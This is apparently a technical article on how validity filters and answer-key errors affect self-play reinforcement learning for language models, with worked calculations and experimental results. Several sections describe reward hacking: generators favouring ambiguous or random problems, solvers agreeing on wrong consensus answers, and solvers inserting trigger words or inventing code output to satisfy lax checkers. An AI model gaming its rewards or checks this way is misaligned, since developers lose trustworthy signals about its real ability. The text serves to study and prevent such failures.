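An answer key that contains a common mistake is worse, because the updates all reinforce that mistake. In the table, the two correct attempts get the same advantage as the two that are wrong in other ways. Lax tests do less harm because they still push the solver away from clearly wrong programs, but they don't reward a correct program more than a nearly correct one.

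The last row is the case of two correct answers described earlier. A checker that accepted both would reward all eight attempts and leave the solver unchanged. With only one answer in the key, the problem produces the largest signal GRPO can give, even though the solver has nothing to learn from it. If training continues, the solver will settle on the stored answer, which is at least correct. Something similar can happen with a perfect checker. According to a mathematical analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever correct approach the solver used most at the start. The greater risk is that the habit spreads to other problems. A solver that repeatedly loses reward for negative square roots may stop considering them in problems that require them.

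### Why selecting for difficulty favours broken problems

Rad and colleagues also find that, without reward errors, GRPO learns fastest from problems that the solver gets right about half the time. Generators therefore often get the highest reward for problems of medium difficulty. But a problem can also have a medium solve rate because it is ambiguous or its answer is random.

R-Zero uses separate models as generator and solver, both starting from the same base model. To score a question, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, collect ten answers from the solver and take the most common one as the key. If p is the share of answers that match it, the generator's reward is

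1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers match, 0.2 when nine match and 0 when all ten do.

Suppose a question has two reasonable readings and the solver takes each half of the time. The generator then earns close to the maximum reward, and the question has an 89% chance of entering the training set, which accepts questions with three to seven matching answers. A sound question that the solver answers correctly 90% of the time has only a 7% chance. As the solver improves, more sound questions become too easy to pass the filter, while ambiguous ones stay in range because mathematical skill doesn't determine which reading the solver takes.

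Absolute Zero's generator earns 1 minus the solve rate, or nothing if the solve rate is 0 or 1. For a problem that each of eight attempts solves with probability s, the average reward is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸.

This peaks at about 0.65 when s is about 26%. A program that picks at random from four values gives the solver a 25% chance of matching the stored output, so it would earn almost the maximum.

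Absolute Zero's two-run check changes this incentive. Such a program passes two independent runs only a quarter of the time, and a proposal that fails the checks counts as badly formatted and receives −1. Its average reward falls to about −0.59, which discourages the generator from writing more. A nondeterministic program avoids that penalty if its output never differs between the two runs. For instance, the earlier program that takes the last digit of a string's hash always passes when both runs share a process. If the solver guesses among the ten digits, the generator's average reward is about 0.47.

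### R-Zero's declining answer keys

R-Zero's generator writes 8,000 candidate questions in each round. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared their answer keys with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The keys' accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. They also repeated the measurement with Gemini as the judge.

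| Round | Keys correct, GPT-4o | Keys correct, Gemini | Solver's average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges differ by 8 to 14 percentage points, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact levels. The levels are also hard to interpret because an ill-posed question may have no correct answer key.

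The solver's score rose from 42.6 before training for three rounds, even as the answer keys got worse, and was still well above 42.6 after the fourth. The score of a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to fall after the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were still correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong keys are not the only cause of the decline. They suggest that models may also lose variety or amplify their own biases when they train only on their own output. When one model played both roles, its scores also fell after the first round. Its key accuracy was lower in every round, at 63.4% in the first and 32.6% in the third.

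The share of wrong answer keys can be higher than the share of wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes a system that trained with its own majority answers as keys. At the start of training, 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a model's wrong answers vary widely, few of them match a wrong key, and the rest correctly earn no reward.

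A wrong answer key does the least damage when a model's answers are scattered, because few of them match it. R-Zero's filter discards such questions. It keeps a question only if three to seven of the model's ten answers match the key, so if the key is wrong, 30% to 70% of those answers would earn a reward for the same mistake.

Training on such keys mostly reinforces what the solver already does. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracked 25 problems during training of this kind. In 22 of them, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three.

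Removing R-Zero's filter still lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4 and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter also removes questions that are too easy or too hard, and that benefit apparently outweighed the harm from the higher share of invalid questions among those it kept.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of invalid questions more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 R-Zero questions, of which 507 (40%) were invalid, and separately on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The two runs performed similarly at first, but by the end the run on the original set averaged 46.5 on seven mathematics tests and the run on the repaired set averaged 49.9. This is good evidence that repairing the questions helped, but it doesn't separate the harm done by invalid questions from the benefit of 507 additional valid ones. A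 third run on only the 766 questions that were valid from the start would have done so.

### Training with and without a filter

The clearest evidence about filters in a self-play loop comes from Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and solver on problems that ask for the output of a Python program, as in Absolute Zero. Their filter admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, every proposal the software can parse enters the store of training problems.

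They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward depended on either the program's actual output or consensus. Under consensus, the reward for an answer was the fraction of the 16 attempts that gave it, so 16 identical wrong answers all earned 1. The generator earned 1 minus the solve rate, where the solve rate was measured against either the actual output or the output the generator had predicted.

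A second set of runs used a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Its expressions can fail, for example by dividing by zero, but they are deterministic. The table shows the final accuracy of all seven combinations in both languages.

| Generator's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
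| Actual output | Actual output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Actual output | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own prediction | Consensus | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Actual output | Actual output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own prediction | Actual output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Actual output | Consensus | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own prediction | Consensus | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter learned, while every run without it ended far below its starting accuracy. The unfiltered runs also collapsed on tests of finding inputs and writing programs.

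Training collapsed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for consensus learned to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps they were earning almost the full reward while getting almost nothing right. Solvers rewarded for matching the actual output gained nothing by agreeing, but the store filled with programs whose output depended on hash seeds, side effects or how decimals were displayed, so the rewards contained little useful information.

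The artificial language supports this explanation. Without a filter, solvers rewarded for the actual output stayed near their starting accuracy, while those with a consensus reward fell well below it. The consensus collapse therefore doesn't require nondeterminism. But the solvers rewarded for the actual output did not clearly learn anything. Each score comes from 150 test problems, which is too few to distinguish 0.58 from 0.53 or 0.61.

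Pu and colleagues also found that in Python, with a consensus reward and no filter, the solver collapsed faster when the generator's reward used the actual output. They suggest that such a generator writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts agree more easily. In the artificial language, however, the solver with this kind of generator finished with an accuracy of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other solver, so the effect may not be general.

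They then let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the filter, using the consensus reward and the generator's own predictions. Accuracy was 0.674 with no leakage, 0.668 when 5% of failing programs got through, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. In the training data, the gap between the reward and true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 at 5% leakage. The collapse was not visible in an average over several kinds of test, which was still 0.329 at 40% leakage, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

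These percentages are the filter's false-accept rates, so they don't directly give the share of invalid problems in training. If 60% of proposals were invalid, a 20% false-accept rate would make 23% of the admitted problems invalid, and a 40% rate would make 38% invalid.

In another run, Pu and colleagues used the strict filter for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failing programs. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict filter and 0.668 for the run that let through 5% from the start. Late contamination might do more harm, but results may also vary a lot between runs. The study appears to have one run per setting, so the position of the threshold between 20% and 40% is uncertain.

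The study is also limited to a single model with 4 billion parameters. Its filter removes both crashing and nondeterministic programs, and no Python run removes only one kind, so the study can't determine how much the second execution contributes. The gradual test of leakage covers only consensus rewards, which never use the program's output.

Pu and colleagues define the generator's reward in a way that may have made the collapse more likely. The generator receives the maximum reward for a problem that no attempt solves, whereas in Absolute Zero it receives none. Without a filter, this rewards the generator for unsolvable problems. The collapse is still strong evidence that this kind of loop needs a validity filter, but without one, Absolute Zero might fail more slowly than this system did.

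### Random reward errors on fixed problem sets

Experiments on fixed problem sets have found much more tolerance for errors. Rad and colleagues explain this with a number, J, which is the share of correct answers that earn a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that ignores correctness has J = 0. For a single problem, they derive how p, the probability of a wrong answer, changes during training:

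dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear if J is positive, but become dominant if J is negative. Random errors that leave J above zero should therefore slow training without changing the final outcome.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker. A checker has this score if, for example, it misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones. According to their equation, the delay grows as the solver improves. With this checker, cutting the rate of wrong answers from 50% to 25% takes about twice as long, but cutting it from 50% to 1% takes nearly five times as long. If the training budget is limited, slower learning means a worse final model.

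Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial reward errors. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 without reward errors. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were correct programs marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were wrong programs marked correct.

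Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for every attempt at a problem. Performance stayed within 1 percentage point of error-free training when they did this up to 20% of the time and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. They warn against treating these figures as a general threshold, because the uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points.

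A short calculation explains this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens with probability r, the average advantage is (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r times its normal value. At r = 30%, the average update is 40% as strong but still points in the right direction.

Separate errors for each attempt resemble a flaky test more closely than errors that affect the whole group, and they lowered the score more. With a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 when errors affected the whole group, 0.864 when they reversed all the results of individual attempts, and 0.854 when they reversed individual test results, compared with 0.900 without errors. The 0.864 and 0.854 figures come from only two runs each.

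Neither kind of random error closely resembles a wrong answer key. Plesner and colleagues draw new errors each time the solver sees a problem, so a problem with incorrect rewards in one pass will usually have correct ones in the next. A wrong key stays wrong in every pass and rewards one particular mistake, which the solver can learn to repeat.

Averaging J over all problems can hide this difference. Suppose 20% of problems have wrong keys, and 40% of the wrong answers to those problems match the key. Over the whole set, correct answers earn a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones about 8% of the time, so J is about 0.72, which looks good. But for the problems with wrong keys, J is −0.4.

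### Errors the solver can learn to repeat

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute earlier claims that models learn well even from entirely wrong answer keys. They re-examined a data set that an earlier study had built from a model's wrong answers to mathematics problems, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. In some cases, the problem had several correct answers and the original key contained only one. In others, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

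Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys. A model trained on them scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less damage, lowering the average score over five tests by 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys, compared with 9.8 points at 100%.

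The incorrect answer keys came from the same base model that Zhu and Kang trained, so the model's usual mistakes often earned a reward. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going unusually well. This setup resembles a loop in which the generator and solver share a misreading.

Random keys were even more harmful. When each key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is surprising because such keys rarely match the model's answers. A possible explanation is that every chance match gets a very large advantage and only whole numbers in that range can match, so the updates favour guessing such numbers instead of cancelling out.

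Real errors also hurt performance. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 problems that ask a model to write a database query answering a plain-language question. Models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the original. In mathematics, five algorithms designed to make training more stable or more tolerant of errors did not close the gap caused by wrong answer keys.

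According to Gupta and Joshi, most of the disagreement disappears when the kinds of error are separated. Errors independent of what the solver writes mainly slow learning, while errors the solver can trigger may stop or reverse it. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of the second kind on decimal addition and subtraction. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the solver stopped improving. Tests for programming problems could have the same effect if they accept nearly finished work.

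In other experiments, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the solver added it to mostly normal reasoning and stopped improving early. When it was "python", the solver began writing code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. In some of the runs that collapsed, the checker had accepted few wrong answers at the start, so measuring its error rate before training would not have predicted the collapse.

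Naturally weak tests can be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained on a fixed set of programming problems with weak tests. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but these programs did not become more common, and results on held-out problems barely changed. The undeserved reward was concentrated on problems that the researchers could identify before training. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the undeserved reward.

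### When the generator adapts

A fixed problem set limits the damage from invalid problems because the solver's behaviour can't add new ones. In a self-play loop, the generator is rewarded for the problems it writes, so if invalid problems receive higher rewards on average, it will write more of them. In Absolute Zero, invalid problems that are accepted can also serve as examples for later problems.

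The share of invalid questions can grow quickly. In Li and colleagues' samples from R-Zero, the ratio of invalid to valid questions grew about fivefold between the first round and the fifth, or by roughly half each round. At that rate, an invalid share of 5% would reach about 57% after eight rounds, so a better starting generator would delay the problem but not prevent it. This is only an illustration, because the growth rate probably depends on the model and the rewards.

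Comparing the two kinds of experiment also suggests that adaptation matters. Li and colleagues' solver scored 3.4 points lower with a fixed set containing 40% invalid questions than with the repaired set. In Pu and colleagues' loop, a 40% leak reduced accuracy almost to zero. But the experiments used different problems and rewards, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

Pu and colleagues argue that the feedback loop makes training less tolerant than Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. They calculate J for their filter as 1 minus the leak rate, which gives 0.6 at the point of collapse. But this J measures how well the filter separates valid problems from invalid ones, whereas the theory's J measures how well a checker separates correct answers from wrong ones. A consensus reward can have a low or negative J in the theory's sense even if every problem is valid.

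A better test would save all the problems from a collapsing run and train a fresh solver on them as a fixed set, with the same rewards. If that solver also collapsed, the problems and rewards would be enough to cause the collapse. If it didn't, the generator's adaptation would be the likely cause.

Strict filtering can also leave such a loop short of new problems. Late in Pu and colleagues' run with no leakage, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the training pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored problems. Letting in invalid programs did not solve this. Accuracy was highest with no leakage, and the share of usable proposals rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues recommend adding problems from outside the loop instead.

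### Rewarding the solver for rejecting a problem

An unsolvable problem can be useful if the checker rewards the solver for recognising that it has no answer. But when an ill-posed problem has a stored answer, ordinary training encourages the solver to invent the missing fact or ignore the contradiction, because doing so can earn the reward and pointing out the fault can't.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested adding unanswerable mathematics problems to training and rewarding the model for declining to answer them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, most of the models tested declined fewer than 10% of unanswerable questions. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer rose from 1% to 81% on a separate set of unanswerable mathematics problems written by people, and from 1% to 94% on a test of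 factual questions. Accuracy on answerable problems fell only slightly.

Unanswerable training problems need reliable labels. If a pipeline marks as unanswerable everything its filter rejects, training will reward the solver for declining each solvable problem the filter rejected by mistake. A judge that mostly rejects hard problems, like the one in *FLAMES*, would teach the solver to decline many that it could learn to solve. A safer method is to start with a sound problem, delete a condition, and confirm that the remaining conditions allow at least two different answers.

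## How can the misses of a filter be measured?

Developers can estimate how many invalid problems a filter misses by planting problems with known defects, having experts audit a sample of what passed, or comparing the rejections of two filters. The filter's rejection count alone does not show this, because if it rejects 60 of 100 problems, the other 40 could all be sound or all be broken. Running the filter on problems known to be good reveals its false rejects.

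### What a rejection count includes

*SciWalker* (2026) describes a system that generates scientific programming problems. The system started from 66,889 outlines, each a chain of operations from scientific software libraries, and ended with 8,178 problems (12.2%). Most of the loss came before any problem was written, when a model judged 45,346 outlines unlikely to make a coherent problem. The last step removed another 8,988 problems that had passed their execution checks, for reasons including difficulty and weak tests. The total removed therefore includes unpromising outlines and easy problems as well as invalid ones. Similarly, Chambon and colleagues kept only 1,302 of their 2,723 cleaned problems because they needed problems on which correct programs differ clearly in speed.

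Repairing failed candidates also changes how many a filter rejects. In *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line problems, 2,856 of 7,446 candidates passed validation at the first attempt and another 3,222 passed after repair, so the rejection rate fell from 62% to 18%. Repair fixes many problems, but like retrying a failed test run, it also gives broken ones more chances to pass.

### Planting known defects

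A developer can break valid problems in a known way and run the filter on them. The share that passes is the filter's false-accept rate for that kind of defect.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for two-player games that a model trains on by playing against itself. The game's code determines who wins and therefore who earns the reward. One model writes the rules and the code, and a model from another family writes a second implementation from the rules without seeing the first. Seven tests then check each game, mostly by replaying two versions of it from the same random seeds.

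The generator proposed 80 games, and four of the seven tests rejected none of them. These tests may be unable to detect anything, or the games may not contain the defects they check for. The tests may also have caught defects that the model then repaired, since failures are sent back to it for revision.

To measure the filter's misses, the researchers took three games written by people: tic-tac-toe, a simple poker game and a trading game. All three passed every applicable test. They then made 30 broken versions of these games, covering eight kinds of defect.

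| Planted defect | Broken versions | Tests that rejected all of them |
|---|---|---|
| The loser is declared the winner | 3 | Agreement with the second implementation |
| Rewards do not sum to zero | 6 | Outcome, agreement |
| The game never ends | 3 | Outcome, agreement |
| Labels for moves are corrupted | 6 | Outcome, agreement |
| A player can see the opponent's hidden information | 4 | Information hiding |
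| A supposed rule change has no effect | 3 | Rule |
| No available trade benefits both players | 2 | Playability, agreement |
| One way of displaying the game changes the result | 3 | Encoding |

The tests caught all 30. Only the comparison with the second implementation catches the inverted verdict in the first row, because the rewards still sum to zero, illegal moves bring a penalty and the game ends. That comparison had rejected just one generated game, so a developer who looked only at rejection counts might have dropped the comparison to save compute.

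A filter that catches every planted defect may still miss natural ones. Researchers plant the defects they have thought of, which are often the ones they wrote the tests for. The trading defect, for example, reproduces a failure that the earlier tests missed and that led the team to add the playability test. Planted defects also tend to be conspicuous. An inverted verdict, for instance, changes the result of every game that isn't a draw.

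Li, Zhang and colleagues also read the rules and code of ten admitted games and found two that differed from their specifications. One had an extra rule for ending the game. The other rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. At that rate, the agreement test, which replays 60 games, would have only about a 3.5% chance of exposing the rounding, even if the second implementation were perfect. A 95% chance would take about 5,000 games. The rounding probably does little harm, because players see the same rounded scores that decide the result. Still, reading ten admitted games revealed two misses, although testing with 30 planted defects had revealed none.

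Planted faults sometimes expose large gaps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests the checks for computer tasks that span several applications. Its system changed values in correct workflows and ran 17,857 altered versions. The written checks caught 31% of the changes, and comparing the results with those of the correct run caught another 36%. The remaining 33% went unnoticed. Some of these may be harmless, because a later step can overwrite or ignore the changed value. A developer should therefore inspect a sample before counting them all as misses.

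The cases used to measure a filter should be separate from those used to tune it. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 35,873 constructed cases to develop a checker for the output of scientific software. They then froze the checker and compared its verdicts with a blinded human review of 200 cases from a later audit. It accepted 2 of the 100 invalid outputs and rejected 2 of the 100 valid ones. With samples this small, either true error rate could be about 6%.

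The same researchers also ran three programs that copy an earlier output instead of computing a new one, and none of them solved any of the released problems. The researchers point out that this isn't evidence of quality, because they had included only problems that all three programs had failed to solve.

### Running the filter on good problems

Running a filter on problems known to be valid measures its false rejects, as in the test of the *FLAMES* filter on MATH. This takes little effort when a trusted collection exists, but problems written by people may be clearer than generated ones, and the filter's false-reject rate may differ between the two.

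Having people recheck generated problems avoids this difference. For *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), reviewers examined 100 random candidates, both accepted and rejected, from each of three validation stages. The last stage tests whether a problem is solvable with all the evidence. The pipeline accepted 85 candidates at that stage, and the reviewers accepted 92. All seven disagreements were false rejects, so the filter had discarded 7.6% of the valid problems, and nearly half of its 15 rejections were mistakes.

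The paper takes this pattern as evidence that the problems it kept are valid, but the sample contained only eight invalid problems. The filter rejected all eight, and a filter that misses 30% of invalid problems would do the same about 6% of the time. The reviewers found no invalid problems in the first-stage sample, so it cannot show whether the filter misses any.

### Auditing the admitted problems

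An expert audit of admitted problems measures the invalid share of the training set directly. If a random sample of n problems contains no invalid one, the same calculation as for rare deviations between program runs gives a 95% upper bound on that share, p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A clean sample of 300 problems therefore still allows an invalid share as high as 1%, or 1,000 invalid problems in a set of 100,000. Labelling cost roughly $8 per problem in *MathDebugger*, so auditing 300 problems at that rate would cost about $2,400. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean problems and about $24,000.

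The bound assumes that the auditors recognise every invalid problem. If they recognise only a share d of them, the bound rises to about 3/(nd). For example, if auditors who notice half of invalid problems find none in a sample of 300, the invalid share could still be up to about 2%.

Audits of this size usually find some faulty tasks. For *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, ten annotators inspected 100 tasks from the final training data that had objective answers. They found faults in at most four, including a question that left out a condition its scoring guide required. The true share of faulty tasks could be as high as about 9%. In *Agent-R²* (2026), a manual audit of 100 synthetic office tasks found that 14 only partly matched the workflows they were based on. Some asked for descriptive calculations where the workflow called for causal analysis.

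The same audit found that 99.8% of the individual scoring criteria were valid, but the two faulty criteria could affect two of the 100 tasks, or 2%. An audit should therefore count defective problems as well as defective parts.

An audit can also lead to a better filter. After their audit, Wu and colleagues added a rule against empty test outputs. Measuring how well the new filter works in general requires a fresh sample, because the rule was based on the audited sample.

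When accepted problems are used to generate new ones over several rounds, the audit sample should include problems from every round. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes 15 such rounds, which produced 37,484 problems. A defect the filter misses early could carry into many later problems, and an audit of the first round alone wouldn't show how far it had spread.

To estimate a filter's false-accept rate, developers need to audit a sample of the rejected problems as well as the admitted ones. Suppose a filter admits 400 of 1,000 problems, and developers estimate from audits that 5% of the admitted problems and 80% of the rejected ones are invalid. The filter has then admitted 20 invalid problems and rejected 480, so its false-accept rate is 20/500, or 4%. It has also rejected 120 of the 500 valid problems.

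A second filter can examine far more problems than experts can. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) applied a model judge to 17,861 software problems whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch. The judge found the tests too loose in 30.0% of the problems and too restrictive in another 17.6%. This suggests that the first check misses a great deal, but the judge's own mistakes affect the figures. If a judge wrongly accepts a share a of invalid problems and wrongly rejects a share r of valid ones, and it flags a share f of all problems, the true invalid share is

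(f − r) / (1 − a − r).

DeepSeek-R1's error rates on ValiMath were a = 0.16 and r = 0.31. If the judge in *Arctic-SWE* had the same rates, its flagged share of 47.6% would mean that about 31% of the problems were invalid. The judge's actual error rates may be quite different, so an expert audit of some of its verdicts would make the 47.6% much more informative.

### Estimating unseen defects from two filters

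Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many invalid problems two filters have both missed. Suppose the first filter rejects n₁ invalid problems, the second rejects n₂, and m of these are the same problems. If the filters work independently, the second should catch the same fraction of the first filter's rejections as of all N invalid problems. So m/n₁ = n₂/N, which gives

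N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Only rejections of problems that really are invalid count, so someone has to remove the false rejects first.

ValiMath's expert labels can be used to test the formula. Using the five-stage procedure of Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected 711 flawed questions and Gemini-2.5-Pro rejected 682, with 640 in common. Together they found 711 + 682 − 640 = 753. The formula gives 711 × 682 / 640 ≈ 758 flawed questions in total, which would mean the two models missed only about five. The experts labeled 848 questions as flawed, so the models missed 95.

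The estimate fails because the models miss many of the same flawed questions. The formula assumes that Gemini-2.5-Pro would catch 640/711, or 90%, of the flawed questions that DeepSeek-R1 missed, but it caught only 31% of them. A defect that neither filter can detect adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, so it doesn't affect the estimate, however common it is.

Choosing judges from different companies may do little to make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correlation between leading models and smaller open ones was only 0.07, so pairing the two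 kinds might give a better estimate of a filter's misses. However, judging responses is a different task from finding flawed problems.

Filters that look for different defects cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose one filter catches 50 programs with random output, another catches 50 ambiguous statements, and only one problem has both defects. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 1 = 2,500 invalid problems, even if only 99 exist and the filters have found them all.

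With a set of expert-labeled problems, developers could measure the dependence between two filters and correct the capture-recapture formula for it, but the same labels would give each filter's miss rate directly. Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. When two similar judges flag fewer of the same defective problems than expected, many defects probably remain, but a large overlap is weak evidence that few do.

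### The order of the checks

Most pipelines start with the checks that need little compute, so that they don't run the heavier ones on problems that are easy to reject. Suppose checking the text takes 1 unit of compute and rejects 30% of problems, while running the code takes 20 units and rejects 40%. Checking the text first takes an average of 1 + 0.7 × 20 = 15 units per problem. If the rejections are independent, the reverse order takes 20 + 0.6 × 1 = 20.6. In general, the check that uses the least compute per rejection should come first.

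If the pipeline makes no repairs and each check always gives the same result for a given problem, the order of the checks does not affect which problems survive. It does affect how many problems each check rejects, because a problem rejected early never reaches the later checks. In *SciWalker*, the execution stage removed about 20% of the candidates that reached it, but that figure excludes the 45,346 outlines that a model had already discarded.

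*GAMESMITH* ran every applicable test on every broken game, so its planted defects show how large this effect can be. The last two columns of this table show how many rejections each test would be credited with if testing stopped at the first failure and the other tests ran in the order listed.

| Test | Rejected when every test ran | Credited if agreement runs last | Credited if agreement runs first |
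|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rule | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Outcome | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Information hiding | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Playability | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement | 20 | 3 | 20 |

If the agreement test runs first, the outcome test appears useless, although it can detect half of the broken games by itself. If the agreement test runs last, it gets credit for only 3 of the 20 broken games it can detect. A pipeline can avoid this distortion by running every check on a small random sample of candidates, including those that have already failed a check. It can still use the order that takes the least compute for most problems.
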